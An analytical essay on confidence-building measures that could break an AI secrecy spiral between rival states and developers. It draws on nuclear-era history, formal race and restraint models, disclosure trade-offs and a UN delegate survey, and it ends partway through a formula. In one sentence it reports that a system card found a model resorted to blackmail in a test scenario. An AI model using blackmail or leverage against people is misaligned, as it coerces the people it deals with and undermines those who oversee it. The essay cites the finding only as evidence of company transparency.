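# Confidence-building measures that could interrupt an AI secrecy spiral

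## How secrecy about AI feeds on itself, and what confidence-building measures are

Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps that make a rival's capabilities or intentions easier to understand, which lowers the risk of a mistaken reaction. The United States, the Soviet Union and the states of Europe developed many of these measures during the Cold War, including direct lines between leaders, advance notice of large military exercises and invitations to foreign observers. Diplomats, researchers and some AI companies now ask whether similar steps could work for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

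Confidence-building measures might reduce the danger of a secrecy spiral. A government that treats advanced AI as a strategic weapon has reason to hide its work. Its rival cannot see what is being hidden, so it assumes the worst, speeds up its own work and hides more of it, which gives the first government more reason to do the same.

### How the cycle turns

Consider two states, A and B, whose laboratories have both published freely. A's laboratories then stop, perhaps to prevent theft or protect a commercial lead, and possibly with no military purpose. B's analysts had judged A's progress from its papers, so they now have less evidence. Suppose they had estimated that A was between six months behind B and six months ahead. Now they can no longer rule out a two-year lead. Their best guess may hardly change, but B's planners care most about the largest plausible lead, because they expect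 underestimating A to do more harm than overestimating it. So B spends more and shortens its testing. It also stops publishing, so that A cannot measure or copy the new effort. A's analysts now face a rival that spends more and publishes less.

The cycle in this example needs only a silence that is consistent with very different situations and planners who fear one kind of error more than the other. It can occur even though nobody has hostile plans or has misread the available facts. Researchers use formal models of technology races to study when knowing more about a rival's progress slows a race and when it speeds it up. Haste can also create safety risks. Ioana Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws on earlier work at the institute to warn that talk of an "AI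 arms race" promotes a "closed, opaque and competitive culture" in which developers may field systems before they are safe.

The spiral is a special case of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, even if neither wants conflict. The best-known analysis of the dilemma is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Even peaceful states have strong reasons to arm against each other when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the postures apart. If defence has the advantage and the difference is plain, they can protect themselves without much alarming anyone.

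Offensive and defensive AI postures are hard to tell apart. A data centre looks the same from outside whether the model inside it will design drugs or break into networks, and one model may be able to do both. Secrecy hides much of the evidence an outsider could have used to judge. Confidence-building measures can make a posture easier to identify, though they can do little about whether AI favours attack.

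### Fission research, 1939 to 1942

Physicists went through something like this before any government had an atomic bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 paper by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the episode from private papers and interviews. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. His British colleagues found the idea alien to science. He tried again when news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939.

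At that point nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the question. No firm request followed for weeks, and in March Joliot's team reported that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and his friends then drew up a proper plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals, which would certify who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support, but Joliot refused in early April.

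His team had several reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia University's physics community. If they withheld their results and others published, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money for their work on nuclear power. They thought German and Soviet physicists would get the manuscripts anyway. A mistaken press release had also given them the impression that the Americans had already published.

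In one case, open publication set off state nuclear programmes. On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote independently to the education ministry and the War Office.

Szilard's side prevailed a year later, as German troops overran France. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. Within weeks his committee had stopped American publication on the subject, without government participation. This secrecy had real value, which any case for openness has to account for. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and they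 withheld the figure. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Breit's committee could keep papers out of print, but outsiders could notice that they were missing. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had done notable work on fission in 1940, discovered during the war that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had the bomb, there would be no time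 to decide whose fault it was that the Soviet Union had abandoned the work.

Spies probably did more to start the Soviet programme than the silence in scientific journals did. According to the museum, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A Soviet spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's research from the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Soviet intelligence also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee judged a bomb feasible. Stalin approved a programme in 1942, but it moved slowly until he ordered a crash effort after Hiroshima.

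Still, Flerov's inference is relevant to AI because an expert can learn more from a field that falls silent after years of publishing than from one that never published. Breit's committee hid the contents of the research but left it obvious that there was a secret. A reader like Flerov therefore had reason for alarm, without any of the facts that might have helped him judge how large the threat was.

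The hydrogen bomb comes closer to completing the cycle. President Truman decided to develop one on 31 January 1950, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee. Advocates of the weapon had won by arguing that the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected, might already be ahead. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, a 1996 article written after a conference of Soviet veterans and Russian historians, reports that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953. American officials and scientists assumed the Soviet Union was making an all-out effort. Soviet leaders watched the Americans closely, and Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 each made the Soviet work more urgent.

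Would better information have stopped this? I doubt that the record allows a confident yes.

The Soviet designers spent years, until early 1954, on one design that could not work. But they had also devised a bomb of their own that did, and Holloway cites the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov's conclusion that in 1950 the two countries had equally large stocks of ideas. Americans who had seen all of this might have pressed on anyway, because transparency calms a race only when the rival is less of a threat than feared.

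### What sets these measures apart from treaties

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. Later agreements in Stockholm (1986) and Vienna (1990) added verification and on-site inspection. Such measures existed before the term did. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963.

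A confidence-building measure can be a single government's decision, whereas a treaty is legally binding and usually takes long negotiation. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the advantages: fewer parties have to agree, governments reluctant to stake their full credibility on a treaty may still take part, and participants can revise a measure as the technology changes. Such measures can also start small and grow into formal rules. This flexibility also makes them easy to abandon. Puscas's framing paper lists the common failures as selective implementation, deception and changes of policy when domestic politics shift, and adds that these measures do not address the root causes of a conflict.

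Confidence-building measures are voluntary, but Puscas found in a longer 2024 report, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, that states come to expect compliance once a practice is established. Governments disagree about what the measures are for. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan held that they complement binding rules and cannot replace them, while the United Kingdom held that a binding instrument could not build confidence by itself.

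Puscas sorts the measures that states have agreed in other fields into three kinds:

- Transparency measures supply information. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, states exchange data on research centres and declare past weapons programmes. Launch notifications and visits to space sites also belong here.
- Cooperation measures set up contact and joint work, such as named contact points for cyber incidents, consultations and training.
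- Constraint measures limit what a state does. The Vienna Document of 1999 restricts how many exercises involving more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks may take place within three calendar years.

Constraints are the rarest of these measures in agreements among many states. They have been more common in agreements between two rivals or within a region, often alongside a duty to notify.

### The measures proposed for AI, and who would carry them out

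OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California convened a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The participants proposed seven confidence-building measures, which Shoker and colleagues described in their write-up of the workshop. The right-hand column shows the category each measure fits in Puscas's scheme, though several could fit in more than one.

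| Measure | What it involves | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A direct line for use in an emergency | Cooperation |
| Incident sharing | Telling others about failures and misuse | Transparency |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents issued with a model on its tests, known risks and safeguards | Transparency |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks that show where a text or image came from | Transparency |
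| Collaborative red teaming | Joint attempts to make a model misbehave, so as to find its weaknesses | Cooperation |
| Table-top exercises | Playing through an imagined crisis | Cooperation |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Giving others the data and tests used to examine models | Transparency |

Nothing on the list is a constraint. Puscas's own list of ideas for states goes further toward constraints, including joint declarations to refrain from using AI in certain high-risk areas and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

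In the Cold War, the parties to confidence-building measures were the governments that owned the missiles and commanded the troops. Companies develop most of the leading AI models and hold most of the information about them, so Shoker and colleagues expect either laboratories or governments to carry out the measures. In this respect the fission episode is a closer precedent than the hotline, because in 1940 university physicists and journal editors held the knowledge, and an American admiral told the physicists to arrange among themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

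Company participation has drawbacks. A firm can publish test results quickly and without diplomats, but it cannot make commitments for its government, and a rival state may doubt that the firm knows how the military uses its models. A firm's silence is also harder to interpret than a ministry's, since the firm may only be competing for customers. Governments can open an incident channel between Washington and Beijing, but they depend on companies for much of the information they would share through it. The workshop's proceedings name authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and American and British research bodies. None listed a Chinese institution, so the proposed measures show what one side's experts thought feasible.

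### Whether an AI secrecy spiral has begun

There are signs of closure in both the United States and China. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the model's size and training compute, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the company introduced identity checks for organisations seeking access to some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. In May 2025, alongside Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced stricter internal security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That September it barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

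Yet AI companies still share a good deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with weights that anyone could download and a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI published open-weight models that August. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 ran to more than a hundred pages and reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, a result that a company intent on concealment would be unlikely to publish.

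These facts show some concealment in both countries, but they don't show that officials in either one raised their estimate of the other because of its silence and then sped up, which is what would turn concealment into a spiral. Each closure also has a simpler explanation in commercial rivalry, fear of theft or fear of misuse. Historians could trace the hydrogen bomb sequence only after Soviet archives opened and participants talked, and comparable evidence about AI would be in intelligence assessments that neither government publishes. The conditions for a spiral appear to exist, but there is little public evidence that a full cycle has occurred.

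Open weights also reassure less than they seem to, because they show only what a developer has chosen to release, not its strongest internal model. If a company that had released its weights for years suddenly stopped, a foreign analyst would be in roughly Flerov's position.

### Where a measure could break the cycle

The first chance to interrupt the spiral comes when a developer decides what to keep secret. Shoker and colleagues observe that research into making models more capable is separate from research into making them safe, so developers can share their safety work and withhold the rest. The separation is imperfect, since a test for a dangerous skill also shows how much of that skill a model has. Even so, much of what a laboratory keeps secret to protect its lead may contribute little to it.

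Once a rival has started guessing, it needs facts that rule out its most extreme guesses. Declarations of computing power and visits to data centres could provide those facts, if the rival believes what it reads and sees. But careless declarations can make matters worse. Puscas found that states submit few and inconsistent forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, and sometimes submit wrong ones because officials ran short of time or agencies failed to coordinate. A rival that compares such a form with public information may become more suspicious.

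A measure can also target the decision to speed up. One side can visibly hold back and invite the other to do the same, or the two can agree on a limit. Whoever moves first risks losing out to the other side, just as Joliot feared losing out to those who kept publishing.

Accidents and attacks need separate treatment because they leave no time to build reassurance gradually. A government that suffers a serious AI-enabled cyberattack while it knows little about its rival's programme may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. A working hotline to the rival government lets it ask what happened before it responds.

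Regular reporting and standing contact between scientists make it harder for either side to go silent again without the other noticing. They also give each side more to lose by stopping. Puscas notes that states reacted most sternly when a government abruptly and unilaterally dropped a long-standing practice of self-reporting, so a state or company that begins to disclose should decide in advance how it would explain stopping.

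## Deciding what to reveal, to whom, and what to keep secret

A government or company that wants to reassure a rival has to decide what to disclose before it decides how. Kinds of information about AI differ in how much they reassure, how much of a lead they give away and how useful they would be to someone planning an attack. Shoker and colleagues use nuclear physics to illustrate their distinction between safety and performance. A model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain the details of building a bomb is a safeguard. The table below uses finer categories. Its entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured these effects.

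| Information | What it tells a rival about intent | Capability it gives away | Use to an attacker or saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions and doctrine | Much if conduct matches the words, little if it doesn't | Almost none | Low |
| Safety methods | Some: the developer takes accidents seriously | Little, though some methods also make a model more useful | Some: attackers can study a published safeguard and look for ways round it |
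| Incidents | Some: an admitted failure makes it easier to believe that an event was an accident | Some: a failure shows what the system was able to do | High until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Total compute | Scale and pace, but not purpose | A rough upper limit on the size of the effort | Low for a national total, higher for a list by site |
| Test results | Some: which dangers the developer looks for | Much: a direct measure of what the model can do | Moderate: they show which models are worth stealing |
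| Data-centre locations | Little, since the buildings look alike whatever runs inside | Some: size and power supply | High: a list of targets |
| Algorithms | Little | Very much: a rival could get the same results with less compute | Moderate |
| Model weights | Little | Everything the model can do | High: a thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and search it for flaws |

The information that reveals the most about capability reveals little about intent. A rival that obtained a model's weights could run the model and still not know what its owner meant to do with it. Published doctrine describes intent, but it is weak evidence because anyone can publish a reassuring statement. Many governments have issued defence strategies for AI that promise safety, testing and responsible use. Puscas counts these as early confidence-building measures, but adds that they don't by themselves build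 trust between adversaries or explain how a government would handle a particular incident. They are more credible alongside a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would have to give up too much to imitate.

The level of detail in a disclosure matters as much as its subject. A national total for computing power is much less useful to a saboteur than the same figure broken down by site. A developer can report that a model fell below a danger threshold without giving its score, or give the score without releasing the test questions. Some facts are also hard to hide. Satellites can find a very large data centre, so confirming its location gives away little, but the location of a small or disguised site is still worth keeping secret.

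### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which disclosing capability can do harm, though disclosure seems reassuring if a rival's fears are worse than the truth. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

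If a team wins and its AI works, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team gains more by cutting corners than by being skilled.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can be careful only up to the point where these two values are equal, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake. Setting them equal gives the paper's formula:

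s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.05 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution. A leader with the 0.05 lead can't just choose to be more careful, because if it set its safety at 0.5, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety just under 0.45. The runner-up would prefer that 45% chance of success to the 0.25 payoff it would get by standing aside.

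Armstrong and colleagues compared this with a case in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even that. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in both rows, but it is hardly available to developers who constantly test their own models. The practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public. If capabilities are private, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and it wins only if every other team is weaker still. If they are public, even a strong leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. As skill matters more, it becomes much less likely that all the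 teams are weak than that two of them are close together. The paper therefore favours sharing when skill matters little and enmity is low, and keeping knowledge private when either is high. However, a footnote adds that secrecy can interfere with the trust that an agreement between the teams would need.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and allows luck to affect the result. In its two-state version, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number m, called decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the better performer's chance of winning approaches certainty. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20.

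The effect of openness depends on decisiveness (m). Two states that know they are close have little reason to skip precautions if doing so barely improves their odds, so both restore them quickly as m falls. A state that can't see its rival and fears it is behind keeps taking risks at lower values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public and private knowledge with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, values at which the older model makes the two almost equally dangerous. Public knowledge was safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was above it.

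Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. If more computing power reliably produces a better model, a small lead matters a lot and m is high. It is lower if the next advance depends on an idea that any of several laboratories might find. Emery-Xu and colleagues think m usually rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American planners could forecast fairly accurately when they would have one. On this reasoning, openness about AI capability is most useful early and becomes riskier as the goal gets closer, but governments tend to become interested in confidence-building measures late.

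The paper offers four historical illustrations:

- American fears of a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, when capabilities were private, led to a rapid build-up.
- The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race in space, and Washington sped up.
- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.
- Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the competition.

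These cases fit the model loosely. The missile example is mostly about how many missiles the United States built, and the paper gives little evidence that American engineers neglected safety. Sputnik alarmed Washington partly because American officials had underestimated the Soviet programme, so the shock came from earlier secrecy as well as disclosure. Steady disclosure might have had a different effect from a single surprise.

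A state that learns it is far behind also may not give up. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing state holds back from using a risky technology when the state is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, although unsafe choices became less common when the private risk was high. A disclosure meant to discourage a rival by showing that it can't catch up could therefore make it more reckless.

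The models deal only with knowledge of capability. Developers can publish a method for testing safeguards or a report of an accident without showing rivals how close the race is, so the models give no reason to withhold either.

### When hidden progress makes restraint harder

In both race models, each team chooses its safety level once. The teams can't watch one another, respond or keep to an agreement over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their work and suggest that information might be more helpful where agreements are possible.

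Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied that possibility after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Their model has two firms, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can keep to the pace of safety research if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees its rival exceed that pace.

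Hidden progress weakens that threat. If a firm's work becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag of length L, a cheating firm can race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). If the safe pace is half the top speed (g = 0.5) and the lag is one year, the firm gains the equivalent of six months of work at full speed before its rival can react.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Take an invented case in which a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 35% and cuts its rival's by about 18%, future profits lose about 14% of their value a year, and the safe pace is again half the top speed. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

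| Yearly rate of disaster once development outruns safety | Longest lag at which the firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None: they race even if they can see everything |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 8% | About 3 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Transparency changes the outcome only when the firms think the danger is moderate. If they think it is small, they race even with full knowledge of each other, and if they think it is very large, each holds back out of self-interest. This version also assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it, which probably makes secrecy look safer than it is. A developer that used a hidden model to speed up its research would benefit before deployment, and the model could cause an accident inside the company.

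More transparency doesn't always help, and a small improvement in monitoring could, at least in theory, leave two wary rivals worse off. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each stop only once and can't be sure the other will ever stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race forever. In that case, slightly faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for the other to stop, so each firm prefers to stop second. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

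The findings of the race models and the restraint models conflict less than they appear to. Telling a close rival the exact size of the gap may make it speed up if no other measures are in place. The same information can support restraint if the two sides have agreed on a pace and each can respond to a breach. A state deciding whether to reveal its capability should therefore consider what the rival could do with the information besides speeding up.

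### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state that would gain from mutual restraint may still be unable to prove its compliance without exposing itself. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that it threatens the security of the state being watched. Information that proves compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center notice of a seminar by Vaynman.

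If a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles, a rival that wants to check must find and count them, which also shows it where to aim. With too little access, the rival can't rule out cheating, but more access might expose the state to a surprise attack. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both sides, and they fail to reach an agreement that would have saved them both money.

AI probably makes this problem worse. A data centre's exterior doesn't reveal its purpose, and the same building may serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency. An inspector would therefore have to learn something about the work itself, which could expose commercial methods or military projects. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit the weapons without giving up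 the civilian benefits.

A confidence-building measure can avoid part of this trade-off because it commits states to less. An arms-control agreement sets a limit, so its parties need a way to detect violations. A state could instead voluntarily declare that its total computing power lies within some broad range. The declaration would only need to rule out a rival's most extreme guesses, and it could do so without revealing where the computers are. It would also be weaker evidence, since the state could still hide a dangerous project while staying within the range.

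The right amount of access may also depend on the history between the two states. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then turn to lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. On this account, rivals that deeply distrust each other can still accept strong inspection, but perhaps only at such moments.

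### Why the weaker side may prefer opacity

A weaker state usually has more to lose from the same disclosure. If it has ten important data centres and its rival has a hundred, and each reveals five, the weaker state exposes half of them and its rival a twentieth. The weaker state may also want its rival to overestimate it. In formal work reviewed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Andrew Kydd found that states thought to be relatively weak tend to arm in private to get better terms in bargaining. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that states prefer to keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely.

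The missile race of the late 1950s shows both the appeal and the drawback of this strategy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The bluff had hidden Soviet weakness, but it also helped push the United States to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. South Africa did better by staying quiet, although its rivals had no similar boasts to respond to.

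China's nuclear policy has long combined openness about intent with secrecy about numbers. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but for decades it has not published the size of its arsenal. A small force is safer when an attacker can't be sure of having found all of it. This doesn't settle what Beijing would accept on AI, where private companies hold much of the information and sometimes publish it for commercial reasons. But Beijing could have a similar reason to keep its total computing power secret, since Washington could use the figure to judge how well its restrictions on chip exports were working.

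Equal disclosure is therefore not always a fair exchange. A stronger state that wants a weaker one to open up might offer more detail than it asks for, or start with subjects the weaker state has less need to hide, such as doctrine and accidents. It could also offer technical help. In their 2022 paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are large, such a pact can work only if the gap between leader and laggard is of certain sizes.

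### Choosing between public, bilateral and third-party disclosure

Public disclosure reaches the most people and is the hardest to take back. Outside researchers can check the claims, and domestic critics can't accuse the government of a secret deal. But the information also reaches criminals, other governments and competing companies at home. Those companies matter when the information is about capability, because Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams add to the danger when all the teams know each other's positions. Doctrine and most safety methods are suitable for publication, and so are test results if the developer leaves out details that would help someone misuse the model.

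Two governments can share more in private than in public. One could tell the other about an unrepaired flaw, for example, or give computing totals for particular companies. But outsiders lose the chance to find mistakes, and each government must worry that the other will leak the information or use it. Allies may also wonder what has been said about them. Governments could report incidents to each other privately first, then make them public once the problem is fixed.

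A third party can report a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. An evaluator inside a company might examine an unreleased model and report only whether development has passed an agreed point. Fudenberg and Koh argue that embedding an evaluator such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI models, would shorten the lag between internal progress and outside knowledge. The evaluator could base its judgement on algorithms and even model weights without either leaving the company.

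The arrangement works only if the rival trusts the evaluator and believes the evaluator saw everything. Beijing may not accept an American organisation, even one that satisfies American companies. Two national evaluators using a common method might be more credible, though each would learn something about the other's tests. Szilard's 1939 plan would have similarly divided the roles between journals and laboratories.

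Companies may act before governments agree on any of these arrangements. Puscas writes that the difficulty of balancing transparency against national security caused long delays in talks on outer space. In the meantime, commercial operators who wanted to protect their investments developed their own best practices, which she describes as, in effect, unofficial confidence-building measures.

### What state delegates said they would accept

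Puscas tested a list of possible measures on government delegates at a UNIDIR workshop in late May 2024, which included representatives of every UN regional group. They scored each measure twice on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Acceptability meant whether the measure was politically feasible, and impact meant how much good they expected it to do. These are some of the average scores:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
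|---|---|---|
| Publicly committing to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Sharing practices for testing and evaluating AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Track II exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publishing how a government reviews the legality of AI-enabled weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
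| A new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A UN group of governmental experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates most readily accepted a step that each state could take alone and that revealed little. They expected agreed principles on dangerous uses to achieve more, but found them harder to accept, perhaps because they involved a political commitment. Military talks scored well on both acceptability and expected effect, and committed states only to talking. On legal reviews, delegates rated paying for other countries' training 3.3 for acceptability and publishing their own methods 3.0, a small sign that governments would rather help others than disclose their own practices. New bodies scored low, but Puscas thinks some delegates were worried about duplicated effort and the strain on small delegations, so the scores don't mean that delegates rejected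 the subject.

The survey is too limited to rank these measures reliably. Puscas calls the results illustrative and says that a larger group might have answered differently. She doesn't give the number of respondents, and a gap of 0.1 between averages may reflect one or two votes. Because the workshop was confidential, she doesn't give scores by country, so the averages can't show whether the United States and China agreed. The list also left out declaring compute, publishing test results and identifying data centres, the hardest disclosures in this section's opening table. A government willing to explain how it tests its models may still refuse to disclose the results.

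## Making a first move alone and getting it matched

A government that knows what it could safely reveal or give up still has to decide whether to wait for its rival, which may be waiting too. The American psychologist Charles Osgood designed a procedure for starting alone at limited risk, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. He described it in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

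Osgood thought the arms race already consisted of unilateral moves, since each side armed without waiting for the other's agreement and each new weapon drew a response. A peaceful step might draw a response for the same reason. He gave an example in a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). The Soviet Union had released the crew of an American reconnaissance plane, President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over, and editorials about both countries had changed markedly.

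### Osgood's procedure

Osgood's rules come down to five steps:

1. Announce the step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The rival shouldn't be able to predict it before the announcement.
2. Carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has responded.
3. Invite the rival to respond in some way, without demanding a response or prescribing its form.
4. Keep the ability to retaliate, so that a rival who takes advantage gains little and pays for it.
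5. Take bigger risks only if the rival matches the smaller ones. If it doesn't, keep making low-risk gestures for a considerable time, even when tension rises elsewhere.

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several of the original rules, which also call for steps in many fields, including science, trade and law. In his 1961 talk, Osgood suggested closing some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not mean to strike first. He later became more cautious, and Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that his 1980 list of ten criteria put much more weight on protecting the initiator from betrayal.

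*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) distinguishes three strategies, including GRIT, in its history of American and Soviet first moves. It illustrates each with the removal of warheads from missiles.

| Strategy | Opening move | If the rival does nothing | If the rival takes advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Remove 50 warheads, announce that more will follow, invite a response | Take further small steps | Probably retaliate |
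| Tit-for-tat | Remove 50 warheads without asking for anything | Wait | Retaliate |
| Conditional reciprocity | Offer to remove 100 warheads if the rival does the same or its equivalent | Withdraw the offer | Withdraw or retaliate |

In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz admired the idea of GRIT but thought it required extreme rationality from officials who were under stress and had little to gain from it. He also expected resistance at home, because factory workers whose jobs depended on the arms race might fear peace gestures more than they feared the race.

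### How far a gesture should change a rival's mind

A gesture is reassuring if trustworthy rivals are more likely to make it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival has a 30% chance of being trustworthy. Out of 100 such rivals, 30 would be trustworthy and 70 would not. If 80% of the trustworthy rivals and 20% of the untrustworthy ones would make a certain gesture, 24 trustworthy and 14 untrustworthy rivals would make it. An analyst who sees the gesture should therefore raise the estimate to 24 out of 38, or about 63%.

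Now suppose the gesture is so cheap that 70% of the untrustworthy rivals would make it too. Then 24 trustworthy and 49 untrustworthy rivals make it, and the estimate rises only to 24 out of 73, or about 33%. The general formula, with prior trust p and with a and b as the chances that a trustworthy and an untrustworthy rival would make the gesture, is:

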